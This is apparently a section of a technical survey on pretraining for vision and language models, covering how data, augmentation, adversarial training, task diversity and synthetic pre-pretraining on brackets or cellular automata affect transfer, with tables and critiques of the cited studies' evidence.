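In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE on the same 2 billion web images, using each method's published training recipe instead of identical settings. The networks had 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They then froze each network, connected it to a language model, and tested it on 16 sets of questions about images. The table shows average scores for networks with 5 billion parameters, the largest size at which they trained all three. The category averages are calculated from their scores on the individual sets.

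| Questions | CLIP | DINOv2 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 72.7 | 74.5 | 70.5 |
| Knowledge | 47.6 | 46.8 | 46.2 |
| Text and charts | 34.9 | 30.2 | 32.7 |
| Visual detail and space | 54.8 | 59.8 | 56.6 |
| Overall | 52.5 | 52.8 | 51.5 |

DINOv2's overall lead is too small to mean much. On one of the 16 sets, a collection of visual maths problems, CLIP's score varied between 11.8 and 20.1 as the network grew, with no clear trend, and a swing that size moves the overall average by about half a point. The differences between categories are larger and match the smaller experiment's results, with CLIP better at text and DINOv2 better at visual detail.

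The ranking depended on network size. With 1 billion parameters, CLIP led DINOv2 by 52.3 to 49.0 overall and by about 13 points on text and charts. With 7 billion, CLIP had hardly improved and DINOv2 led by 53.9 to 53.0 overall, while CLIP's lead on text and charts had shrunk to about 4 points. Testing only small networks would therefore have favoured captions more than testing only large ones.

Training the largest DINOv2 network on 8 billion image views instead of 2 billion raised its text and chart score from 31.4 to 39.4. But in linear tests, its score for labelling every pixel of a scene fell from 49.1 to 42.1, and its error in estimating depth rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

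The training data still mattered a great deal. A DINOv2 network with 5 billion parameters averaged only 46.3 when trained on ImageNet, though it also saw fewer images in total. Fan and colleagues also trained a DINOv2 network with 2 billion parameters on only the web images that contained charts, tables or documents, which made up 1.3% of the collection. It scored 40.4 on text and charts, compared with 26.8 for DINOv2 and 36.1 for CLIP when each was trained on the whole collection. Choosing suitable images can therefore make up for the lack of captions, but CLIP might also have improved with the filtered images.

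The question sets measure transfer, not performance under a specified distribution shift. DINOv2 and MAE also cannot classify images zero-shot unless someone trains a link between their image features and text, so they cannot be compared directly with CLIP on the zero-shot robustness for which it became known.

### Augmentation as part of the task

In contrastive learning and self-distillation, the augmentations define which images count as the same, so changing them changes the task. Augmentations can also have a large effect in supervised training. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different augmentations and tested it on Geirhos and colleagues' images with conflicting shape and texture.

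Standard training uses random crops that may cover as little as 8% of an image. Such a crop can cut off most of an object's outline but still show its texture. Training with centre crops instead raised the share of shape choices from 19.5% to 28.4%. The next table shows the results of keeping random cropping and adding other changes one after another. All figures are percentages.

| Change, added to those above | Shape choices | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
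|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Distorted colours | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Crops covering at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| Changes applied more often | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Three times as much training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

Distorting the colours produced most of the gain on sketches. After that, shape choices more than doubled, but accuracy on sketches rose by only 2.4 points. This is further evidence that a preference for shape can grow without a comparable gain in robustness.

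Augmentation can also make one task look better than another. SimCLR classified by shape in 37.0% of conflicts, compared with 21.9% for ordinary supervised training. But SimCLR also distorts and blurs its training images. When Hermann and colleagues trained a supervised network with the same augmentation and for the same length of time, it classified by shape in 40.4% of conflicts. The contrastive loss therefore did not cause SimCLR's advantage.

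The task still had some effect. A network trained to predict how far each image had been rotated chose the shape 32.3% of the time. Hermann and colleagues suggest that textures that look the same at every angle don't help with this task.

### How contrastive features can transfer without being invariant

Suppose a developer needs to classify sketches but has labels only for photographs, along with some unlabelled sketches. Conventional methods try to make the features of the two domains indistinguishable. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that contrastive pretraining on both domains, followed by fine-tuning on the labelled photographs, was competitive with strong methods of this kind, even though the resulting features still differed between domains. Their theoretical explanation is that contrastive pretraining can represent domain and class separately.

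An example of how this could work uses four groups of images: dog photographs, cat photographs, dog sketches and cat sketches. Augmentation links two groups to the extent that it can produce similar views from both. Suppose the link strength is 10 within a group, 2 between groups that share only the animal, 3 between groups that share only the style, and 1 between groups that share neither.

For one form of the contrastive loss, the best features are the leading eigenvectors of the 4 × 4 table of these strengths. Each feature is +1 for some groups and −1 for the rest, and the network keeps those with the highest eigenvalues. The last column shows the eigenvalues if the link between groups that share neither animal nor style has strength 4 instead of 1.

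| Feature | +1 for | Eigenvalue, link of 1 | Eigenvalue, link of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All four groups | 16 | 19 |
| Style | Photographs | 10 | 7 |
| Animal | Dogs | 8 | 5 |
| Mixed | Dog photographs and cat sketches | 6 | 9 |

With a link of 1, a network with room for three features keeps the constant, style and animal features. Only the animal feature separates the labelled photographs, so a simple classifier trained on them will use that feature and will also work on sketches. The features are far from invariant, since style has a higher eigenvalue than animal.

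With a link of 4, the network keeps the mixed feature and drops the animal feature. The mixed feature also separates dogs from cats in photographs, but its sign is reversed for sketches, so the classifier would label every photograph correctly and every sketch incorrectly.

The argument therefore assumes that the pretraining data includes both domains, that images sharing an animal or a style have stronger links than images sharing neither, and that the network has limited room for features. It also assumes that the classifier avoids unnecessary features. If the pretraining data contains no sketches, the argument gives no reason to expect transfer to them.

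### Adversarial pretraining

Adversarial training makes a network learn from the most harmful small change to each image. Ordinary training minimises the average loss L(x, y). Adversarial training minimises the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)

where δ is a change to the pixels and ε limits its size. The result is a network that is less sensitive to small changes but usually less accurate on ordinary images.

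Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that adversarially trained networks often transferred better than standard ones despite lower ImageNet accuracy, which had been a good predictor of transfer in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments. For one architecture, adversarial training reduced ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer from 96.1% to 97.3%.

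The comparison of adversarial and standard pretraining covered 12 downstream datasets. With frozen features, the adversarially trained networks averaged 73.6% and the standard ones 68.5%. More than half of this gap came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning the whole network removed most of the advantage, with averages of 87.3% and 86.6%.

ImageNet accuracy still predicted transfer among networks trained with the same ε. Across six architectures with ε = 3, it explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy. Robustness to small changes hardly varied in the earlier experiments, which hid its separate effect.

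The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest that the best ε depends on how fine the important details are. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore changes smaller than ε, so if two classes differed only in one pixel, by less than ε, the network would learn to ignore the only difference between them. CIFAR images are tiny, and enlarging them for the network spread each original pixel over many new ones, which made the differences between classes larger. When the researchers shrank the images in all 12 datasets to CIFAR's size before enlarging them, the accuracy curves became much more alike.

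The downstream tests measured transfer to ordinary images, so they do not show that the networks remained robust after fine-tuning. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to adversarial changes is a poor guide to robustness under natural shifts.

### Features for robot control

In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) tested 15 pretrained vision networks on ten simulated robot tasks, such as opening a microwave. They froze each network and trained a small controller on its features to imitate expert demonstrations. They then tested the controllers, without further training, under different lighting or textures or with distracting objects added.

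Networks designed for robot control, some of which had learned from videos of people handling objects, did well in the original scenes, but the best of them ranked only seventh out of 15 in the altered scenes. One network's success rate fell from 39.9% to 6.6%. A small transformer trained on ImageNet with DINO did better than all three robot-control networks in the main comparison.

For vision transformers, the best predictor of success was how well the network's attention picked out objects, although nobody had trained it to do so. Burns and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap between the attended area and the object by the total area they cover together. If the attention covers 60 pixels, the object covers 80 and they share 40, the index is 40/100, or 0.4. ImageNet accuracy and shape preference were poor predictors for transformers, though shape preference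 looked promising for ResNets.

Burns and colleagues did not test every predictor on the same networks. They had no ImageNet classifiers for five networks, including the robot-control ones, so they left these out when they tested ImageNet accuracy and shape preference. They suggest that augmentation mattered more than whether pretraining used labels, because networks trained with DINO or the contrastive method MoCo, which use more augmentation, often did better than those trained with masked prediction. But they did not vary augmentation on its own, and the networks also differed in data and task.

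On a real robot, a MoCo network picked up a screwdriver in 4 of 10 attempts under new lighting and with the screwdriver in new positions. A robot-control network of similar size failed every time. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance.

### Predicting categories or continuous values

The choice of task also affects whether image generators can recombine familiar factors. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared four models that first compress an image into a grid of vectors. MaskGIT replaces each vector with the index of the nearest codebook entry and learns to predict hidden indices. The other three predict continuous values.

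| Model | Fills in masked parts | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| MaskGIT | Yes | A codebook number |
| GIVT | Yes | A mixture of normal distributions over vectors |
| MAR | Yes | A vector, by removing noise |
| DiT | No | Vectors, by removing noise |

The models trained on some combinations of factors such as shape, colour and size, then had to generate others. MaskGIT did much worse than the rest when a new combination differed from every training combination in two factors. The largest improvement was from MaskGIT to GIVT, which also uses masking and does not remove noise, so neither of those features explains MaskGIT's failure.

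MaskGIT's loss treats code numbers as unrelated categories. If the correct entry is dark red, the loss penalizes predicting a slightly lighter red as much as predicting blue. A continuous loss penalizes the lighter red less. Farid and colleagues suspect that this helps the network keep the factors separate, but say they can only speculate about the mechanism. Adding a second, continuous loss to MaskGIT's internal features recovered part of the missing ability.

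The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the loss, because MaskGIT also received codebook numbers as input where the others received vectors. The results also depended on the information the models received about the factors. When the researchers left out each factor's label in a random 10% of training cases, even DiT failed on several new combinations.

In a test with driving videos, the continuous model produced two unseen combinations of time of day and turning direction 2.6 and 3.1 times as often as the categorical one, though both models' success rates were modest. Language models usually predict tokens as categories, so a similar weakness in them would matter a great deal, but there is little evidence for it. On a card game that required combining two rules, a version of Llama that reasoned in continuous vectors solved 12.3% of problems, compared with 4.9% for one that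 reasoned in words. However, that experiment didn't vary how the model was pretrained.

### The number of tasks in pretraining

Pretraining data can also contain many small tasks with the same objective. Language models can often learn a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many tasks a transformer must be pretrained on before it can learn new ones in context.

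Each of their tasks was a vector w of eight numbers. The transformer received up to 16 examples of an input x and a target y = w·x + noise, and predicted each target from the examples before it. The researchers drew M different vectors at random from a normal distribution for pretraining, and new ones from the same distribution for the test.

They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first assumes that only the M pretraining tasks exist. It estimates w as a weighted average of them,

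ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The second, ridge regression, allows for every possible vector:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X and y contain all the examples so far. Suppose w is a single number, the pretraining tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and σ² = 0.25. The new task is w = 0.5, and the first example is x = 1, y = 0.5. The first predictor then estimates w as 0.96, and ridge regression estimates it as 0.40. After four such examples, the estimates are 1.00 and 0.47. The added examples increase the probability that the first predictor assigns to w = 1, even though the correct value is 0.5.

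With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more, it began to do better than that predictor on new tasks, and with enough it came close to ridge regression. This is surprising because the first predictor has the lowest possible pretraining loss. The transformer did slightly worse than that predictor on the pretraining tasks and much better on new ones, so something other than the loss led it to the more general solution.

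The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More examples of the same tasks moved the transformer towards the first predictor below this threshold and towards ridge regression above it. Adding data without adding tasks could therefore help or hurt performance on new tasks, depending on how many tasks there already were.

The threshold varied across transformers, and was roughly 2,900 tasks for a smaller one. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold, while larger networks and vectors with more dimensions raised it. The new tasks were all linear and came from the same distribution as the old ones, so they were new only in a fairly mild sense. The experiment doesn't estimate how many tasks a language model needs.

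Later theory covers a wider range of tasks. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove an upper limit on a transformer's average squared error on new tasks, not counting unavoidable noise:

4R√((χ² + 1)E) + 2B

R bounds the size of the correct answers. E measures how far the transformer falls short of the best predictor for the pretraining tasks, and B is the error of that best predictor on the new tasks. χ² measures how much the distribution of tasks has shifted. A large enough transformer with enough pretraining data can make E arbitrarily small, so the shift eventually has almost no effect on the first term.

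This limit works only if χ² is finite, which requires the pretraining distribution to cover every kind of task in the test. But χ² is infinite when the pretraining vectors come from a finite list and the test vectors are drawn from a normal distribution, so the limit cannot explain why Raventós and colleagues' transformers solved tasks that were not on the list.

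## Pretraining on synthetic, rule-generated data

Raventós and colleagues trained a transformer on regression problems made of random numbers, yet it learned a general method from them. Language models can also benefit from pre-pretraining, in which they train briefly on sequences generated by a simple program before training on natural text.

Data without natural content make it easier to work out what transfers. A web corpus contains facts, vocabulary, styles and sometimes copies of the test questions, any of which could help a model later, while a string of brackets contains none of these. If training on brackets helps a model learn English, either the model has learned something about structure, such as how to relate each symbol to an earlier one, or early training of any kind leaves the weights in a better state for learning, for example by changing their size. Researchers need controls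 to rule out the second explanation.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, describe the procedure in three steps:

1. A program generates a synthetic corpus.
2. A network with random weights learns to predict the next token of this corpus, for far fewer steps than ordinary pretraining takes.
3. The resulting weights replace random ones as the starting point for pretraining on text. Some researchers keep all the weights. Others reset those tied to particular tokens, since a token that stood for a bracket may now stand for part of a word.

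### What the generators produce

- In nested brackets, or Dyck languages, each closing bracket matches the most recent open one, as in ( [ ] ). k-Shuffle Dyck has k types of bracket and lets them interleave, as in ( [ ( ] ) ). A sequence is valid if, for every type, closings never outnumber openings along the way and the totals are equal at the end.
- Set copies a list without its duplicates, as in 1 2 2 | 1 2.
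- A cellular automaton is a grid whose cells all change at once according to their neighbours. If each cell takes the state of the cell to its left, a row of four might go 2 7 7 1, then 1 2 7 7, then 7 1 2 7. In a neural cellular automaton, a small network with random weights serves as the rule, so every new set of weights gives a new rule.
- A formal derivation is a chain of logical steps, such as "p; if p then q; therefore q".
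- Fractals are images that repeat their own shape at smaller scales. To draw one, a program can start at any point in a triangle, move halfway towards a random corner, mark the spot, and repeat. The marks form triangles within triangles.

### From music to brackets

In *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020), Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky trained networks on music and artificial languages before natural language. In *LIME* (2021), Yuhuai Wu and colleagues trained networks on synthetic exercises in deduction, induction and abduction. If the rule is "swap the two symbols", the case is "a b" and the result is "b a", deduction finds the result from the rule and the case, induction finds the rule from the case and the result, and abduction finds the case from the rule and the result. Gu and colleagues credit these exercises with helping networks generalise to new combinations.

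Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, in *Injecting structural hints* (2023), used synthetic data to give language models three biases, then fine-tuned the models on English, Japanese and Basque. The first bias was towards nested structure. The second was towards links between tokens that no context-free grammar can produce, as in k-Shuffle Dyck, where brackets can cross. The third was towards a vocabulary in which a few words are very common and most are rare.

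In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) pre-pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on formal languages, then trained it on natural text. It reached the same loss as a model trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of natural text alone, using 33% fewer tokens, and generalised better on linguistic tests. Formal languages also lowered the loss more efficiently than the same amount of natural text.

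They attributed the gain to what later work calls a grammatical prior, a bias towards structure that brackets and sentences share. In "the dogs that chased the cat bark", the verb "bark" belongs with "dogs" despite the clause between them, much as a closing bracket can match an opening one with other brackets in between. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* proposes that a formal language transfers well if it has such hierarchical dependencies and a transformer can learn it. As evidence, Hu and colleagues showed that attention heads (the parts of a transformer that let one position draw on others) from the formal-language stage remained crucial for the model's results on syntax tests.

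### Structure or better-scaled weights

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation that early training merely improves the condition of the weights. They pretrained two-layer transformers on one generator at a time, then fine-tuned them on simple tasks, with ten random seeds each. In one task, the network was given 30 labelled values and had to return the value for a given label. Pretraining on Dyck sequences raised accuracy on this task from 10% to 98%. Pretraining on a one-dimensional cellular automaton helped little with that task but raised accuracy at adding numbers with their digits reversed from 76.4% to 91.0%.

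The gains disappeared when the researchers shuffled the tokens within the synthetic sequences. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which preserves the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. Training a network to focus its attention more narrowly did not reproduce the benefit, so in these small networks the benefit depended on a precise arrangement of weights.

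With larger networks and natural data, a tiny amount of synthetic training reduced the natural data needed. A model first trained on 2.1 million synthetic tokens needed only 55% of its 655 million tokens of web text to match the loss of a model trained on all of them. The figure was 67% for code and, with 10.4 million synthetic tokens, 86% for mathematics. The tasks that worked best were Set, Sort (which puts a list in order) and Union (which merges two lists without duplicates). More synthetic data often brought no further gain.

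### Cellular automata

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, gave every training sequence its own random rule. They used 12 × 12 grids with ten possible states per cell. A rule network f looks at the 3 × 3 neighbourhood Nᵢ of cell i, and the program draws the cell's next state with probabilities

softmax(f(Nᵢ) / 0.001)

Dividing by such a small number makes the outcome nearly certain. The program cuts each grid into 2 × 2 patches and treats each of the 10⁴ possible patches as a token. A grid takes 38 tokens, including markers for its start and end, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens holds about 54 successive grids. The model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the later ones. The setting resembles that of Raventós and colleagues with an enormous number of pretraining tasks.

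The researchers trained language models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. They measured speed as

speed-up = T_scratch / (T_synthetic + T_text)

where T_scratch is the number of text tokens that an ordinary model needs to reach its final perplexity, and the other terms are the tokens that the pre-pretrained model needs to get there. After 164 million automaton tokens, the largest model learned from 98 billion tokens of educational web pages 1.6 times as fast and finished with 6% lower perplexity. Models trained on mathematics or code finished with 4% to 5% lower perplexity. At a smaller size, the automata even did better than a first phase on 1.6 billion tokens of natural text, almost ten times as much data.

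Gains on reasoning tests were smaller. On a set of school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, the success rate rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

Lee and colleagues also varied how predictable the automata were, measured by the compressed size of a sequence as a percentage of its original size. For web text, which compresses to 60–70%, sequences that compressed to more than 50% worked best. For code, which compresses to 32%, the best range was 30–40%. This pattern rests on very few comparisons so far, but if it holds for other kinds of data, developers could choose a generator by compressing a sample of their text.

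The two groups disagree about which parts of the network produce the benefit. A transformer alternates attention layers, which combine information from different positions, with MLP layers, which process each position separately. For web text, Lee and colleagues found that the attention weights mattered most and that keeping the MLP weights did harm. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues found that the MLP weights helped more with natural language and the attention weights more with pure code. The groups used different generators, so the location of the useful structure may depend on the synthetic data.

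### Rule-generated data for vision

Researchers pretrained networks on rule-generated images years before they pretrained language models on data from neural cellular automata. According to Lee and colleagues' review, networks trained on fractals and other procedural images learned features that transferred well to photographs. One explanation is that these images share statistical properties with natural scenes, such as looking similar at different scales.

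In *Can You Learn to See without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained vision transformers on procedural data containing no images, and found that this warm-up helped the networks learn from images afterwards. The benefit therefore cannot come from the data resembling natural scenes. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues suggest that procedural data may teach mechanisms that work for more than one kind of input.

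### A test with larger models

In September 2026, Yamaguchi and colleagues published a broader comparison. They used models with 500 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and five kinds of starting data:

- k-Shuffle Dyck, with 64 types of bracket
- MP-Struct Core, a bracket language with extra markers that show which brackets belong together
- Set
- neural cellular automata
- natural text from the same source as the later pretraining data, as a control

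The four pretraining mixtures were C4, which is all web text; SmolLM3, which has 15% code and mathematics; OLMo3, which adds scanned academic papers; and Marin, which is 92.6% web text. The first phase lasted 500 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, and the standard pretraining run lasted 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens. Two runs of 3-billion-parameter models continued to 100 billion tokens, and one run of a 7-billion-parameter model continued to 75.5 billion tokens.

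Yamaguchi and colleagues tested k-Shuffle Dyck and the natural-text control with all four mixtures at the three smaller model sizes, but they tested the other generators only at 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, they tested only k-Shuffle Dyck with Marin.

They scored the models on ten benchmarks of reading, science questions, common sense and word prediction. The table shows the change in average score, in points, compared with a 3-billion-parameter model that started from random weights. The control's figures for each mixture are calculated from its individual benchmark scores.

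| Starting data | C4 | SmolLM3 | OLMo3 | Marin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +1.8 | 0.0 | +1.9 | +1.3 |
| MP-Struct Core | +1.7 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| Neural cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| Set | −9.0 | −8.0 | −3.9 | −7.8 | −7.2 |
| Natural text | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The control shows that 500 extra steps of training on text do not explain the gains. The average gain from k-Shuffle Dyck was 0.8 points at 500 million parameters and 1.4 at 1 billion, and it did not shrink as models grew to 3 billion.

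The gain also persisted with longer training, at 1.6 points on C4 and 1.2 on Marin after 100 billion tokens. On Marin, the pre-pretrained model scored higher after 63 billion tokens than the ordinary model did after 84 billion. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain averaged 0.6 points and ended at 1.0.

The next table compares the reported savings. The studies differ in what they hold equal, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

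| Study | Parameters | Text tokens without pre-pretraining | Tokens saved | Equal in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1 billion | 1.6 billion | 33% | Loss |
| Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues | About 124 million | 655 million | 45% | Loss |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 billion | 98 billion | About 38% | Perplexity |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3 billion | 84 billion | At least 24% | Benchmark average |

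As the papers now stand, earlier work on pre-pretraining went beyond the 1 billion parameters and 2 billion tokens that Yamaguchi and colleagues give as its limit. Lee and colleagues report models with 3 billion parameters and 98 billion tokens, and Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues went up to 1.3 billion parameters and about 10 billion tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues add a 7-billion-parameter run and a comparison of several generators across several mixtures.

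### When the gains disappear

Code and mathematics also have nested structure, so they might make bracket data redundant. To test this, Yamaguchi and colleagues changed the composition of Marin. Raising the share of mathematics from 1.3% to 17% left the gain from brackets almost the same, at 2.0 points. The gain was 1.5 points with Marin's web text alone and fell to 0.2 points with only code and mathematics.

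They conclude that the benefit requires web text. But the ten benchmarks are mostly in ordinary English, and a model trained only on code and mathematics may do too badly on them to show any benefit from the earlier pretraining. Lee and colleagues found lower perplexity on code and on mathematics when they tested models on the same kind of data they had trained them on. The loss of the benefit without web text may therefore depend on the choice of benchmarks.

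The OLMo3 results are harder to explain. OLMo3 has the same share of web text as the Marin version with extra mathematics, but pre-pretraining before it did not help at 3 billion parameters and lowered scores by 0.5 points at 1 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues leave the cause open. One clue is that models trained on OLMo3 without pre-pretraining hardly improved with size. Their averages, calculated from the individual benchmarks, were 42.5, 43.7 and 42.8 at the three smaller sizes, compared with 47.2, 50.7 and 54.3 on Marin. Whatever limited the larger models on OLMo3 may also have cancelled the benefit of pre-pretraining.

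### Grammar or retrieval

If k-Shuffle Dyck gives a model a grammatical prior, it should improve the model's grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". k-Shuffle Dyck raised the BLiMP score in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and mixture, but only one gain was stable, meaning that the average gain over six checkpoints was larger than the standard deviation. By the same criterion, 10 of the 12 gains on the ten benchmarks were stable.

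A comparison with the control strengthens their case. Averaged over the 12 combinations, BLiMP scores rose by 0.7 points after training on brackets and by 0.6 after training on the same amount of natural text. Grammar scores and general performance also sometimes moved in opposite directions. On OLMo3 at 1 billion parameters, brackets raised the BLiMP score by 4.1 points but lowered the benchmark average. After 100 billion tokens of C4, the pre-pretrained model scored 64.4% on BLiMP, compared with 79.9% for the ordinary model, but did better on the other benchmarks.

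Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that models instead learn long-range retrieval, the ability to find and reuse something from much earlier in the text. They tested this with passages in which a list of nouns appears twice, and measured the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives each token. Training on brackets lowered this score in all 12 combinations, by 0.055 on average, or nearly 6% more probability per token. Training on natural text lowered it by 0.015. The largest benchmark gains also came on tests that depend on an earlier passage.

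Other studies make the idea plausible. Dyck sequences taught Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues' small transformers to look up labelled values. Lee and colleagues found that training on automata produced many attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token, 22 times as many as in random networks. (That comparison is with networks that had learned nothing, so it doesn't show that ordinary language models lack such heads.)

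The retrieval score is a weak measure, though. It covers the whole passage, including the first list, so a model that is simply better at English will also score better. A cleaner measure would compare the probabilities of the same nouns on their first and second appearance. The score also failed to track the benefit when Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the Marin experiment at 3 billion parameters with two more seeds:

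| Seed | Benchmark gain | Change in retrieval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.9 | −0.073 |
| 2 | +1.9 | +0.014 |
| 3 | +1.7 | −0.040 |

The model gained as much on the benchmarks with the second seed as with the first, but its retrieval score got slightly worse. On OLMo3, all three useful generators improved the retrieval score but did not raise the benchmark average.

### Why Set failed

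The retrieval account depends heavily on Set. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that brackets and automata require a model to find a specific earlier position, whereas Set only requires it to track which tokens have appeared. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, and it has several problems.

Set, which removes repeated values from a list, requires more than a record of which values have appeared, because the output must keep their order. To turn 5 3 5 8 3 2 into 5 3 8 2, a model that has just written "5 3" must find the next new value in the original list, which is 8. By contrast, k-Shuffle Dyck does not strictly require a model to find matching brackets, because one counter of open brackets per type is enough to determine which closings are allowed.

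There is also direct evidence that Set can teach retrieval. When Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues kept only the attention weights of a network trained on Set, accuracy at looking up labelled values rose from 11.3% to 88.9%. When they kept all the weights, accuracy reached only 18.9%, so something in the other layers interfered.

Differences in training could explain why Set helped in one study and hurt in the other. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues used sequences of at most 128 tokens, counted errors only on the output, and reset the token embeddings before training on text. Yamaguchi and colleagues used sequences of 2,048 integers, counted errors on every token, and kept all the weights. If the input values were drawn uniformly at random, about 1,300 of the 2,048 integers in each sequence were impossible to predict. Training on them might teach a model to spread its predictions evenly, which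 is a poor starting point for learning English.

The Set scores also varied widely during training. On SmolLM3, the score fell by 8.0 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3 across checkpoints, so the drop was not stable by Yamaguchi and colleagues' criterion. Repeating the experiment with short sequences and errors counted only on the output would show whether the failure comes from the task or from the training method.

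### How firm the results are

Yamaguchi and colleagues trained each configuration only once, except for the two arms of the repeated Marin experiment, so a gain that is "stable" across checkpoints may not hold with another seed. The repeated experiment supports the main result, because the gain stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points while the ordinary model's average varied by only 0.5. It does not support smaller differences, such as the one between MP-Struct Core and k-Shuffle Dyck, and the gains of 0.3 to 0.5 points at the earlier stages of the 7-billion-parameter run could be due to chance.

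The BLiMP results are more uncertain. In half of the 12 combinations, the change at the final checkpoint had the opposite sign to the average change over six checkpoints. With SmolLM3 at 500 million parameters, the change was a gain of 2.9 points at the final checkpoint but a loss of 0.3 points on average. Someone who checked only the final checkpoints could easily see a gain in grammar that wasn't real. Because the results vary this much between checkpoints, they also cannot rule out a small real gain.

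Synthetic data therefore seems to help at these sizes. The evidence that the benefit comes from better grammar is poor, and there is at best suggestive evidence that it comes from retrieval.

### Letting a language model write the generator

People designed all the generators above. PRECOCIAL, the search method that Gu and colleagues published in October 2026, automates the design. It works as follows:

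1. A large language model writes a Python program that generates abstract symbols, starting from familiar ingredients such as brackets, cellular automata and LIME's inference exercises.
2. A small transformer trains on the program's output, and a copy of it is then fine-tuned on the target data. The copy's error is the program's score.
3. The language model sees the score and rewrites the program.
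4. If the new program scores at least as well as the best so far, the small transformer keeps what it has learned. Otherwise it returns to its last accepted state.

After ten rounds, Gu and colleagues compared the best programs with other sources of synthetic data on four collections of text and code. With the same amount of pretraining and 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the best programs gave an average perplexity 0.155 lower than the language model's first program and 0.486 lower than no pretraining. More than three-quarters of the 0.486 reduction comes from one collection of Python functions. On another collection of Python code, the best programs brought no gain.

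On three of the four collections, networks pretrained on data from the *Procedural Pretraining* generators did worse than networks with no pretraining. Gu and colleagues trained on this data for 60,000 steps, whereas the original experiments used only small amounts of synthetic data, and using more did not always help. The networks were also tiny, with 0.69 million parameters.

The search also provides evidence about what transfers. In one experiment, the target task was planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks, but Gu and colleagues showed the language model only its programs and their scores. The model wrote no rules about planning, yet networks trained on its programs solved 19.6% of the problems, compared with 21.6% when it could see the task and 1.9% with the hand-written generator. Results varied greatly between runs, so the experiment could have missed a real difference between hiding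 and showing the task. Still, programs from the block-stacking search worked about as well on text and code as programs optimised for those data, which suggests that the useful part was general structure.

### Efficiency, accuracy and robustness

None of these language-model studies measured performance under a stated distribution shift. They report loss, perplexity, benchmark accuracy and the number of tokens or steps saved. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues drew the training and test data for their simple tasks from the same distribution. Gu and colleagues moved programs between text, code and puzzles, but fine-tuned the networks on each new target, so they measured transfer.

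For images, the one relevant result is Ramanujan and colleagues' finding that fractals did much less than photographs for robustness to new wildlife cameras.

BLiMP measures whether a language model recognises correct grammar, but not whether it prefers grammatical features to surface ones. Warstadt and colleagues found that a model can recognise correct grammar and still prefer surface features, so pre-pretraining on brackets could change a model's preference without changing its BLiMP score. Yamaguchi and colleagues have released their checkpoints, so others could test this by fine-tuning the pre-pretrained and ordinary models on Warstadt and colleagues' ambiguous sentences. If brackets do instil a grammatical prior, the pre-pretrained models should follow the form of the main verb more often than the presence of the word "the".

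## Choosing the text mixture for a language model

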